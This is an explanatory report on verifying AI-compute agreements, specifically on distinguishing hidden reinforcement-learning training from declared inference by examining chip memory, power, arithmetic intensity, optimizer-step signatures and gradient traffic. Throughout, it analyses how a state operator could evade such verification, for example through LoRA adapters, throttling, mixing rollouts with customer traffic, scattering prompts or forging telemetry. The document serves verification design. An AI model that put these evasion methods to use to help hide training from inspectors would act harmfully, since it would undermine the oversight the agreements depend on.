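# Distinguishing reinforcement learning from permitted inference on monitored AI chips

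## Why an AI agreement would need to tell training from inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and inference uses the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. Both run on the same specialised chips and consist mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrict the training of powerful models but could still let states run the models they already have. Checking compliance would then require finding out whether a chip is being used for training or inference. This is hard for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model writes many answers, a program or a person scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of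 the chip time goes into writing the answers, which differs from other inference only in its purpose.

Suppose a state has joined such an agreement and registered 10,000 AI chips. It is allowed to use them to serve one existing model to hospitals, ministries and paying customers, but not to train that model further. The state is the operator, the party that runs the chips and may be hiding training. The verifier is the outside party that checks whether the operator keeps to the agreement. A monitored chip is one whose activity the verifier can measure in some way, and declared inference is the running of the named, permitted model that the operator has reported. If the operator cheats, there may be little visible change, because customers can still get their answers while some of the chips are used for part of the night to train the model to be better at, say, finding flaws in software.

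The crude alternative is to switch the chips off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals and treated shutting down a whole facility as a last resort for when other checks leave doubt. They expect reliable checks on chip activity to make shutdown unnecessary, which would make states more willing to sign. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) add that shutdown could sacrifice a great deal of economic value or disrupt critical services. A limit on only the largest training runs would be simpler to check, but it would miss the state in the example, which starts from a finished model. Scher and Thiergart expect substantial danger to come from further training and use of existing models.

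### What a chip does in training and in inference

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a forward pass, the chips pass a numerical representation of the tokens through the model's layers, multiplying it by each layer's weights, and produce a probability for every possible next token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, so operators spread a model of this size over many chips.

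Inference needs only forward passes, and it has two phases. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws more power than decode, which is limited by memory speed. Scher and Thiergart cite figures from Meta's report in which 16 chips running the Llama model handled roughly 5,000 tokens a second in prefill and 1,000 in decode.

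Training adds a backward pass and an optimizer step. After the forward pass, the software compares the output with a target and condenses the difference into one number, the loss. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The optimizer step uses the gradients to change the weights. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the gradient and *η* is a small step size. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages for every weight they train, which take up memory that inference doesn't need. From here on, "weight update" means any change to a model's parameters made to improve its behaviour, whatever method produces it.

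The forward pass reveals little about whether a chip is running training or inference. Training on existing text processes tokens in parallel, much as prefill does, and reinforcement learning generates its own text through ordinary prefill and decode. Unlike inference, training also includes a backward pass and an optimizer step, but these may take up only part of the time.

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then train it further in later rounds (post-training). Reinforcement learning is usually part of post-training, as is fine-tuning on chosen examples. Post-training can leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes them and trains a small addition. A layer that would multiply its input by a matrix *W* instead multiplies it by *W* + *BA*, and training changes only the two thin matrices *B* and *A*. If *W* has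 16,384 rows and columns, matching the internal width of the Llama model, it holds 268 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, *B* and *A* together hold 524,288 numbers, about 0.2% as many. The run still sends forward and backward passes through the model, but the optimizer step becomes tiny, and an inspector who compared only *W* before and after would find no change.

### Three questions about the same chip

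Someone who asks whether the registered chips "are training" may mean any of three things.

Whether a chip is updating weights is a question about its current operation, and the physical evidence is the memory, traffic and power that a backward pass and an optimizer step require.

The verifier can try to check whether a chip is running the declared model by re-running a sample of the declared inputs on that model and seeing whether the outputs match (recomputation). A chip that serves a secret model should fail this check even though it updates no weights.

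Whether a chip's outputs will be used for training depends on what someone does with them later, perhaps in another building. The chip performs the same arithmetic whether a person reads the output or a training program uses it, so measurements of the chip alone cannot show how its outputs will be used.

The answers differ in ordinary cases. In the table, a rollout is a response or sequence of actions that a model generates for scoring during reinforcement learning.

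| Activity on the monitored chips | Updating weights? | Running the declared model? | Outputs used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | No | Yes | No |
| Serving a secret model trained elsewhere | No | No | No |
| Answering customers, and training a LoRA addition in idle minutes | Yes | Yes, for the customers | Possibly |
| Generating rollouts for a training run in another building, before any update | No | Yes | Yes |
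| Generating rollouts for that run after improved weights have come back | No | No | Yes |

An operator who computes the weight updates in another building can therefore pass a test for such updates on the monitored chips throughout the training run. The identity test can detect a change only after a weight refresh, when updated weights are loaded onto the chips that generate rollouts. The wording of the agreement also matters a great deal. A rule against updating weights on registered chips would still allow those chips to supply rollouts to a training run elsewhere. Enforcing a rule against supplying rollouts would require evidence about where the generated text goes.

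### How earlier proposals drew the line

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design in which the chip records the evidence. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would pause the work, copy the share of the model's weights held in memory and log a fingerprint of the copy. The owner would later have to produce a record of the training (data, settings and intermediate weights) that leads to those weights, and the verifier would re-run segments of it. The design does not depend on recognising training from outside. Shavit considered that problem unsolved, because there was no straightforward way to tell a training job from, say, climate modelling on the same hardware. Inference seemed easier to handle, because the verifier could snapshot the model in memory and check it in a similar way.

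Shavit's worked examples assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so the state with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,000 snapshots a day. Each should match the declared model. But this check depends on the firmware copying the right part of memory, and Shavit noted that different programs keep their weights in different places. If a LoRA addition were stored outside the copied region, no snapshot would show it.

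One sample rule in Shavit's paper would cap the performance of any model that had gone through more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for code generation. Shavit also suggested guarding against forged records by making the owner commit to the training data before the run begins, but saw no obvious way to extend this safeguard to online reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data as it learns.

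In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that companies that rent out computing power already collect enough data, for billing and maintenance, to recognise large-scale pre-training and large-scale inference. The distinction relied largely on size. They expected a frontier pre-training run in 2024 to involve tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among them and little outside traffic. The paper grouped reinforcement learning with fine-tuning in a separate category, "enhancement". These categories are reasonable for a regulator interested in the biggest runs, but they help much less here, because a reinforcement learning run on a few hundred chips need not show any of those signs of scale.

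Scher and Thiergart considered a harder case, two governments that distrust each other, and were more sceptical. Power draw and chip utilisation may well differ between training and inference, but a state can hide the difference by training less efficiently. If training ran a chip at 40% of its theoretical maximum and inference ran it at 20%, the state could throttle training to 20% to match. Training would then need twice the time or twice the chips, which a determined state might accept.

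They saw two more robust options. Inspectors could get temporary access to the code, record what an approved job looks like on the operator's own chips, and then watch for deviations from it. Or the operator could divide the chips into pods of about 128 with only a low-bandwidth connection between pods, because chips that share a large training run have to exchange gradients, whereas inference only sends tokens in and out. For the Llama model, they estimated 131 gigabytes a second for training and 85 kilobytes a second for inference, a factor of about 1.5 million before allowing for compression or less frequent exchange. The bandwidth limit works against large runs that span many pods, but it doesn't affect a LoRA run that fits inside one pod.

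Their analysis concentrates on pre-training, but they note that states may later need to cover post-training and inference as well. They also describe how the bandwidth limit could become ineffective. If most training compute shifts to generating high-quality text for models to learn from, weight updates become a small part of the total, and the limit does not slow the generation. Reinforcement learning that spends most of its chip time on rollouts fits this description closely.

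According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to establish that the declared uses of AI chips are true and within the rules, and that no undeclared uses exist. The evidence would come from six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. For the state with 10,000 chips, the verifier would have to determine whether declared inference accounts for everything the chips did. The paper considers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a week of post-training on a few hundred chips is too small to fall within its scope. Baker and colleagues also expect operators to be able to get round the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research has advanced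 considerably.

### Who controls the readings

These proposals reach different conclusions partly because they assume different kinds of cheater. The least capable is a cloud tenant, who rents chips and controls only the software running on them, while the provider owns the building, the network and the meters. Heim and colleagues judged it close to impossible for a tenant to alter billing records, such as the type of hardware and the hours of use. A tenant can still affect other readings by changing the workload, for instance by using unusual number formats, choosing a less efficient algorithm or leaving memory and arithmetic units partly idle. Each of these tricks reduces performance, and on a run worth tens of millions of dollars the loss may be enough to deter a tenant from trying.

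A state that owns the hardware can do all this and can also forge the readings. Forgery matters most for telemetry, the power, temperature and utilisation figures that a chip reports about itself. Shavit acknowledged that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat the mechanisms by which a chip proves what firmware it runs, and relied on later physical inspection to find the damage that most such attacks leave. A government might also make several firms each contribute a few chips to one hidden run. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents prepared to spend billions of dollars on evasion, so they want verification to raise the cost of cheating at least a hundredfold, far more than a 20% slowdown would.

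An AI company that runs its own data centres is an intermediate case between a cloud tenant and a state. Heim and colleagues warn that when the developer and provider are in effect the same firm, the provider has a reason to collude, and the verifier loses an independent source of information. So a detector that works on a tenant's chips has been shown to work only where someone other than the tenant controls the measurements. To monitor a state, the verifier needs its own sensors or a way to detect forged readings.

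### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A detector usually divides a chip's readings into short periods called windows and flags the ones that look like training. Its detection rate is the share of training windows it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted windows it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, or without some idea of how rare training is.

Suppose the verifier collects 10,000 windows, and the operator was training in 100 of them. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 95 of the training windows and 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones, so only 16% of its 590 alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the detector would raise about 10 false alarms alongside the 95 true ones, and an inspector could follow up on all of them. Accuracy is a poor measure of these detectors, because one that never raised an alarm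 would be right 99% of the time.

Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, because of the consequences when a provider reports an innocent customer to a regulator. Errors could do more harm in an agreement between states, where following up an alarm may mean letting foreign inspectors read code that the government keeps secret. An operator that has to do this every week because of false alarms will soon leave the agreement.

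A modest detection rate can be good enough because a training run lasts for many windows. If the detector had an independent 5% chance of flagging each of 100 training windows, it would have a more than 99% chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). This helps only if the detector flags permitted windows far less often than training windows. Assuming independence also overstates the chance of detection, since a disguise that fools the detector in one window will probably fool it in the next. The operator can also make every window harder to judge by diluting the weight updates with a larger amount of real inference, so that training fills little of any window the verifier measures.

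## How reinforcement learning divides its compute between generation and updates

A reinforcement learning run uses part of its time or chips to generate text, even if the operator is not trying to hide the training. A detector can find weight updates only in the remaining time or on the remaining chips. Papers on reinforcement learning systems commonly report that generation takes most of the compute. Whether this is true depends on the measure, because generation's share of the same run can differ when measured in time, chips or arithmetic operations.

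### One step, from prompts to new weights

Suppose the state with 10,000 registered chips secretly trains a model of 32 billion weights to find flaws in software. Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, say 512 programs, each with a flaw the operator already knows. The chips run the current model on every program 16 times. These 16 rollouts differ because the software draws each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make this stage more efficient, points out that a rollout may also include tool use. In that case, the model alternates between writing text and waiting for a tool's result, and the chips repeat the prefill as the context grows.

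A program scores each rollout, here with 1 for naming the right flaw and 0 otherwise. For other tasks, the scorer may run the model's code against tests or use a second model as a judge. Simple scoring takes almost no time. It took 0.003 hours over 150 steps in the first reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to train reasoning models for Cantonese. Scoring with a judge model needs AI chips, but this is also inference.

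The software then turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others for the same prompt. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimization, the advantage of rollout *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, *μ* is the mean reward of the group and *σ* is the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 rollouts find the flaw, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one rollout finds it, that rollout gets +3.87. A success therefore counts for more on a program where the model usually fails. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero (software adds a tiny constant to *σ* to avoid dividing by zero). The chips have then paid the full cost of generating the group and the model learns nothing from it.

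Some systems do not use this formula. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect whose training subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict the expected reward, so the operator has another set of weights to update.

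The backward pass computes, for every token in every rollout, how the weights would have to change to make that token more likely. The software multiplies this change by the rollout's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of good rollouts more likely and those of bad rollouts less likely. The optimizer step applies the combined result. One batch of rollouts can supply several optimizer steps. An earlier Prime Intellect run on a 32-billion-parameter model generated 4,096 rollouts at a time and split them over eight optimizer steps (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*).

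The step ends with a weight refresh, and the loop starts again. The refresh takes very little time over fast links inside a data centre. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's training system, reports 2.3 seconds for a model with 405 billion weights. Jaghouar and colleagues sent 62 gigabytes of weights to contributors over the internet, and each refresh took 14 minutes on average.

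### Arithmetic and chip time

Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations per token. Training on a token takes about 6*N*. The forward pass accounts for 2*N* and the backward pass for 4*N*, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the intermediate results passed between layers. These estimates exclude the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

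In the example, 512 prompts with 16 rollouts of 8,000 tokens each come to 65.5 million tokens. With *N* at 32 billion, generating them takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and training on each rollout once takes 12.6 × 10¹⁸. The update needs three times as much arithmetic as generation, so the common claim is wrong if "compute" means operations.

It is right when compute is measured in chip time, because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. To add one token to each answer in progress, the chips have to read all 64 gigabytes of weights from memory, however many answers there are. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic, together with the stored intermediate results of each answer, as the main limit on rollout speed. Larger batches help because all the answers in a batch share one reading of the weights. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) tested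 a 7-billion-parameter model on a single H100 and found that output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to 128. Training doesn't have this problem because it processes the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel, as prefill does.

If generation runs at 5% of the chips' peak speed and training at 40%, each token takes as much chip time to generate as 40*N* operations at full speed (2*N* / 0.05), and as much to train on as 15*N* (6*N* / 0.4). Generation then takes 40/55 of the chip time, or about 73%. On chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak of an H100, the step takes 23 chip-hours of generation and 9 of training.

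The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If generation reached 10% of peak, its share would fall to 57%, and if it ran at a third of training's efficiency, the two would take equal time. Many trainers also save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass, as both Prime Intellect runs did. This raises training compute to about 8*N* per token and lowers generation's share from 73% to 67%.

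So far the example has used every rollout, but real runs throw many away. Jaghouar and colleagues discarded groups whose advantages were all zero and kept sampling until they had a full batch of useful ones. Senghaas and colleagues also dropped rollouts that had taken too long, because too many weight refreshes had happened while the model was writing them. A discarded rollout costs 2*N* operations per token for generation and nothing for training, so both of generation's shares rise:

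| Rollouts used for training | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 73% |
| Half | 40% | 84% |
| A quarter | 57% | 91% |
| A tenth | 77% | 96% |

Generation uses more arithmetic than training only when the operator discards more than two thirds of the rollouts. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows the same effect in measured time. It compared several ways of choosing rollouts for a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, each of which sent the same number of rollouts to the trainer. The update took 104 to 115 seconds with every method, while generation time depended on how many rollouts the method sampled.

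An operator could disguise training by deliberately discarding rollouts to make updates rarer, but this would take much more chip time. Using only a tenth of the rollouts would cut updates from 27% of chip time to 4%, but each update would take about 7.5 times as much chip time, including generation. The extra rollouts may let the operator pick better training examples, which would make up for some of the added chip time. Diluting the updates with paid customer requests would waste much less, because the operator would have served those customers anyway.

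### What published runs report

Most published figures are shares of time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of each step. Generation took a smaller share in their own tests because the answers were shorter. *EfficientRollout* (2026) and *SRT* (2026), which both propose ways to speed up generation, found that generation took close to two thirds of the time on small models. Where generation and training run on separate chips, papers usually report how many chips each received. The table compares these figures with the one published count of operations.

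| Run | Model size (weights) | What the figure counts | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues, shorter answers | Not compared here | Time per step | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | Not compared here | Time per step | 58% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7 billion | Time per step | 64% on average |
| *SRT* | 1.5 billion | Training time | 65% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, first stage | 30 billion | Training time | 23% |
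| *CantoneseLLM v2*, second stage | 30 billion | Time per step | 87% |
| Senghaas and colleagues | 106 billion | Chips | 73% (352 of 480) |
| Wu and colleagues | 8 to 405 billion | Chips | 47% to 50% |
| Piché and colleagues | 7 billion | Chips | 38% (48 of 128) |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 32 billion | Operations | About 82% |

Much of the spread comes from the length of the answers. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, training the 30-billion-parameter model took 41% of the time, nearly twice as much as generation. In the second stage, generation took longer than training as the model's reasoning grew longer. Rollouts in that stage averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time.

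The split of chips between generation and training depends on the operator's choices, so it is weaker evidence about the workload. Piché and colleagues gave more chips to training than to generation, and they treat the split as a setting to tune until neither side sits idle too long waiting for the other. Wu and colleagues divided their chips almost evenly in a test with only four rollouts per prompt. Senghaas and colleagues gave 73% of their chips to generation, which matches the worked example partly by luck, since their model, answer lengths and discard rate all differ from those in the example.

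The operations figure is the hardest to interpret. Jaghouar and colleagues report about 4.5 times as much computation for inference as for training. By the 2*N* and 6*N* rules, fewer than one generated token in 13 would then have reached the trainer. They did discard uninformative groups, but this would be a very high discard rate, and the figure may reflect the chips' rated capacity more than the arithmetic they performed.

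Generation's share rises as answers get longer and falls as decoding gets faster. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions problems that need 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using a method that needs little compute to guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks in parallel. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), generation took 65% to 72% of step time before speculative decoding was added. In one of the paper's two settings, the technique cut generation from 100 seconds to 57, while training stayed at about 31 seconds.

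Generation usually takes most of the chip time when answers are long, but updates still take a substantial share of most of these runs, often a fifth or more of the time or chips. An operator who wants updates to fill only one or two percent of a verifier's windows has to deliberately arrange the run that way.

### Three ways to arrange the chips

In the simplest layout, all the chips generate, then all of them train, and the cycle repeats. With 256 chips, the worked example would need about 328 seconds of generation and 123 seconds of training per step. Every chip would run backward passes for about two minutes out of every seven and a half, so any measurement window longer than five and a half minutes would include part of an update.

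This layout wastes time at the end of each generation phase, because training cannot start until the last rollout is finished. When *EfficientRollout* timed a batch on an 8-billion-parameter model, half of the requests finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took 123. The chips therefore spent about three quarters of the generation phase on the slowest 1% of requests. Adding chips doesn't help much. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that each chip then has fewer answers to work on at once, so memory speed limits the whole system.

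The operator can instead give generation and training separate pools of chips but still run the pools in turn. Each pool can then use settings that suit its job, but one pool is always idle. If the 256 chips in the example were split into 186 for generation and 70 for training, each phase would take about 450 seconds and the step would take 900, twice as long as before. Wu and colleagues found that separating the pools did not fix poor utilisation as long as the work remained sequential. A verifier would see one group of chips that never computes an update, goes idle at regular intervals and then receives new weights.

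In an asynchronous layout, the generating chips keep working with slightly old weights while the training chips compute the next update. A step therefore lasts as long as the slower of the two jobs, about 450 seconds in the example. That is no faster than sharing the chips, because the example assumes the same efficiency in both layouts. In practice the asynchronous layout is faster because it removes idle time and lets the operator tune each pool of chips. On 1,024 chips, Wu and colleagues cut a step for the 405-billion-parameter model from 636 seconds in the alternating layout to 241 seconds with asynchronous pools. Further tuning, including 8-bit numbers for generation, reduced this to 60 seconds.

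Systems differ in how they handle rollouts that are unfinished when new weights arrive. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps several versions of the model running in the generating pool, so that the whole pool need not change version at once. Fu and colleagues interrupt the rollouts, load the new weights, recompute the stored intermediate results and continue from the same token. Senghaas and colleagues also continue interrupted rollouts on the new weights, and report that a step of about 1,500 seconds would otherwise take more than twice as long. A rollout continued on new weights comes from more than one set of weights, so a verifier who recomputed it on any single set could find that part of it did not match.

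In an asynchronous run, the workload on the chips that generate rollouts looks much like that of a busy inference service. Senghaas and colleagues generated rollouts on standard inference servers with added commands for changing the weights. They started a new group of rollouts as soon as one finished, which kept the load constant.

### Rollouts beside chat and bulk inference

Permitted bulk jobs, such as evaluating a model or writing synthetic data, share most of the features that distinguish rollouts from chat. This is the main difficulty for a verifier who might use those features to detect reinforcement learning.

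| Feature | Rollouts | Chat serving | Evaluation and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Many copies in one step, and again in later steps | Mostly different | Often several copies, usually in one pass |
| Batches | Large and full | Follow customer demand | Large and full |
| Very long answers | Can delay the next update | Delay one customer | Delay the end of the job |
| Waiting user | No | Yes | No |
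| Weights | Change during the run | Fixed until a declared upgrade | Fixed |

Before training, Senghaas and colleagues had a smaller model answer each of 21,200 maths problems eight times to measure how hard the problems were. That job produced about 170,000 scored answers without changing any weights. An observer monitoring only the chips would find it difficult to distinguish the job from one large batch of rollouts.

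Repetition over weeks is more distinctive. *NgramRL* (2026) notes that the same prompts recur in later training steps, and *SRT* found that the answers to a repeated question stay highly similar from one pass through the data to the next. Both use this repetition to speed up generation. An operator could hide much of it by scattering the copies of a prompt over different servers and times. The servers would then process the prompt 16 times instead of sharing one prefill. For a 500-token prompt and 8,000-token answers, under the same efficiency assumptions as before, that adds less than 1% to the chip time for generation. Scattering doesn't hide the repetition from a verifier who can sort a full log of prompts, although the operator could still declare the job as an evaluation.

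Large batches are also easy to disguise. Piché and colleagues point out that modern inference software can add new requests to those already in progress, so an operator can mix rollouts with customer requests on the same chips. Small batches containing only rollouts would take much more chip time, because decode is so inefficient at that size. The long tail of stragglers disappears once the operator replaces each finished rollout with a new one, as efficient systems already do. Since no user is waiting for the rollouts, the operator can run them when customer demand is low, though this slows the training run.

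Rollouts may also be identifiable from what the servers send back. Gholipour and colleagues explain that the trainer needs the probability of every generated token, and that these must agree with its own calculations. Chat customers rarely need these probabilities. But the trainer can instead recompute them from the text, as Jaghouar and colleagues did because the values from their inference software were numerically unstable. The extra forward pass would add about 9% to the chip time in the example.

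The changing weights are harder to remove. The operator can refresh them less often, but the rollouts then come from an increasingly outdated model. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rollouts up to four steps old worked as well as fresh ones. Piché and colleagues could take 32 optimizer steps on rollouts from one set of weights, but training broke down when they tried 64. An operator can therefore make rollouts resemble a permitted bulk job with roughly a tenth more chip time, but the generating chips will still need new weights periodically.

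## What a weight update changes in memory, traffic and power

Rollouts can look like permitted inference, but computing a weight update makes chips do work that inference doesn't require. They keep intermediate results that inference would discard, store extra numbers for every weight they train, run a backward pass and an optimizer step, and exchange gradients with other chips. The visibility of each trace depends on how the operator arranges the run, and several nearly disappear when the operator trains a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model.

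### Memory

Serving the 32-billion-parameter model from the running example takes 64 gigabytes of memory for the weights, at two bytes each. Ordinary training with Adam takes 16 bytes per weight. The LoRA column assumes that LoRA adds 160 million parameters, 0.5% as many as the model has.

| Held in memory (gigabytes) | Inference | Full training with Adam | LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 64 | 64 | 64.3 |
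| 16-bit gradients | 0 | 64 | 0.3 |
| 32-bit copy of the trained weights | 0 | 128 | 0.6 |
| Running average of the gradients | 0 | 128 | 0.6 |
| Running average of the squared gradients | 0 | 128 | 0.6 |
| Total | 64 | 512 | About 67 |

The software keeps the 32-bit copy because a single update changes most weights very little. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, any change smaller than about one part in 500 is lost to rounding, so the software adds up the small changes in the 32-bit copy.

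Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results from each layer's forward pass, because the backward pass uses them to compute gradients. Suppose the model has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, and stores the equivalent of 20 vectors of that width per layer for every token. One rollout of 8,000 tokens then needs about 105 gigabytes. If the operator stores only each layer's input and repeats the forward pass to get the rest, this falls to about 5 gigabytes, plus working space for one layer. LoRA saves much less here because its backward pass still runs through the whole model.

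Inference also stores intermediate results, but only the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the model needs to process later ones. At 2,048 of these numbers per token in each layer, a common size for a model like this, an 8,000-token answer takes about 2 gigabytes. But a busy server works on many answers at once, and 50 of this length would take as much memory as the activations of one rollout.

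These totals are a poor guide to the memory used on any single chip. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold the 512 gigabytes of training state, at 64 gigabytes per chip. A single H100 that serves the model by itself also holds 64 gigabytes, so its memory reading would be about the same. If the operator spread one copy of the training state over 256 chips, each would hold just 2 gigabytes of it. A chip's memory reading also doesn't always change with its workload, because inference software often reserves most of the free memory at startup, and training software tends to keep memory reserved after a computation has finished with it. A verifier would need to know what the memory contains, or to add up the readings from all the chips in a run and compare the sum with what the declared model should need.

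### Arithmetic and memory traffic

Training on a token uses more energy than reading it, because training adds a backward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), a study of detectors that use readings from the chips themselves, treats this extra energy as unavoidable for any operator. However, a verifier usually measures energy per second, and a chip running prefill at full speed can perform as many operations per second as one running a backward pass. The extra arithmetic is therefore evidence of training only if the verifier also knows how many tokens the chip processed.

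LoRA also weakens this trace. It needs almost none of the weight gradients, which account for half of the backward pass in full training, so training compute falls from 6*N* operations per token to about 4*N*.

Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, is a clearer sign of the kind of work the chip is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its memory can deliver about 2 trillion bytes a second, so the chip needs to perform roughly 156 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. Below that threshold, memory speed limits how fast the chip can work. For an H100, the threshold is about 300 operations per byte.

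Consider one square weight matrix with *n* rows and columns, and a batch of *B* tokens. Multiplying them takes 2*Bn*² operations. The chip has to read the matrix (2*n*² bytes), read the inputs and write the outputs (together 4*Bn* bytes), so

intensity = 2*Bn*² / (2*n*² + 4*Bn*) = *Bn* / (*n* + 2*B*)

When *n* is 5,120, a prefill of 4,000 tokens performs about 1,560 operations per byte, and a training forward pass over 8,000 tokens performs about 1,940. Both are far above the threshold, so they can keep the arithmetic units busy and draw high power. The matrix multiplications in the backward pass have about the same intensity, so a burst of prefill can resemble training.

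Decoding a single answer gives an intensity of about 1. Larger batches raise it, but the chip must also reread each answer's stored keys and values for every new token. With 128 answers in progress and 4,000 tokens of context each, the 32-billion-parameter model reads about 134 gigabytes of keys and values and 64 gigabytes of weights to add one token to every answer. The intensity is then about 45, still far below the threshold. A chip that only decodes therefore looks different from one that trains. But a service that writes short summaries of long documents spends much of its time in prefill, and an operator could choose such a service to disguise training.

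Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses average power and utilisation to place a job in a region of arithmetic intensity, then uses patterns over time to separate jobs that share that region.

### The optimizer step

Adam does very little arithmetic per byte. For each weight *w* with gradient *g*, it updates two running averages and then the weight itself. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly early in training, the step is

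*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − *η* *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

where *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how slowly the averages change and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is about 15 operations. The chip reads 14 bytes for each weight (the gradient, the 32-bit weight and the two averages) and writes 14 back (the two averages and both copies of the weight). The intensity is about 0.5, lower even than decoding a single answer. The units that multiply matrices have nothing to do.

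Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip and found that the optimizer step was the clearest sign of training. The step appeared as a brief, deep dip in power. They attribute the dip to the memory limit, which makes the step draw less power than the forward and backward passes around it. The dip is shorter with LoRA.

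How often the dip appears depends on the run. In the asynchronous layout of the running example, about 70 chips compute updates and each training step takes about 450 seconds. Suppose these chips form nine servers of eight, each with a full copy of the training state. For each optimizer step, Adam has to move 896 gigabytes in each server, or 112 gigabytes per chip. At an H100's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes at least 33 milliseconds. Even if the operator splits each batch into eight optimizer steps, as Jaghouar and colleagues did, the eight together take little more than a quarter of a second of the 450-second training step. For the LoRA addition, one optimizer step could take less than a fifth of a millisecond.

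Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made lasted five seconds and contained at least one complete optimizer step. In the running example, only about one five-second window in 90 would contain an optimizer step, or eight in 90 with the split batches. The other windows on those chips would show forward and backward passes, so a detector meant for large reinforcement learning runs can't depend on the optimizer step alone.

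### Gradient exchange

Each of the nine servers computes gradients from its own share of the rollouts. The servers must average these gradients before the optimizer step so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. The 16-bit gradients take up 64 gigabytes. Commonly, the servers pass pieces of the gradients around a ring, first to add them up and then to share the result. Each of *k* servers sends 2(*k* − 1)/*k* times the size of the gradients, which for nine servers is about 114 gigabytes.

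That averages 0.25 gigabytes a second over a 450-second step. This is far less than Scher and Thiergart estimated for training the Llama model, because a reinforcement learning run with a large batch exchanges gradients rarely. It is still about 3,000 times their estimate for inference, although their figures are for a larger model. For the LoRA addition, each server would send about 0.6 gigabytes per step, or 1.3 megabytes a second, which is about 15 times the inference estimate. If the whole LoRA run fits inside one server, none of this traffic crosses the network between servers.

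Traffic inside a server is much less useful as evidence, because inference can also keep the links between chips busy. When inference software splits each layer over eight chips, the chips combine their partial results twice per layer. For the example model, this is about 1.3 megabytes per token. A server processing 50,000 prompt tokens a second, which would use about 40% of its peak speed, would combine 65 gigabytes of partial results every second.

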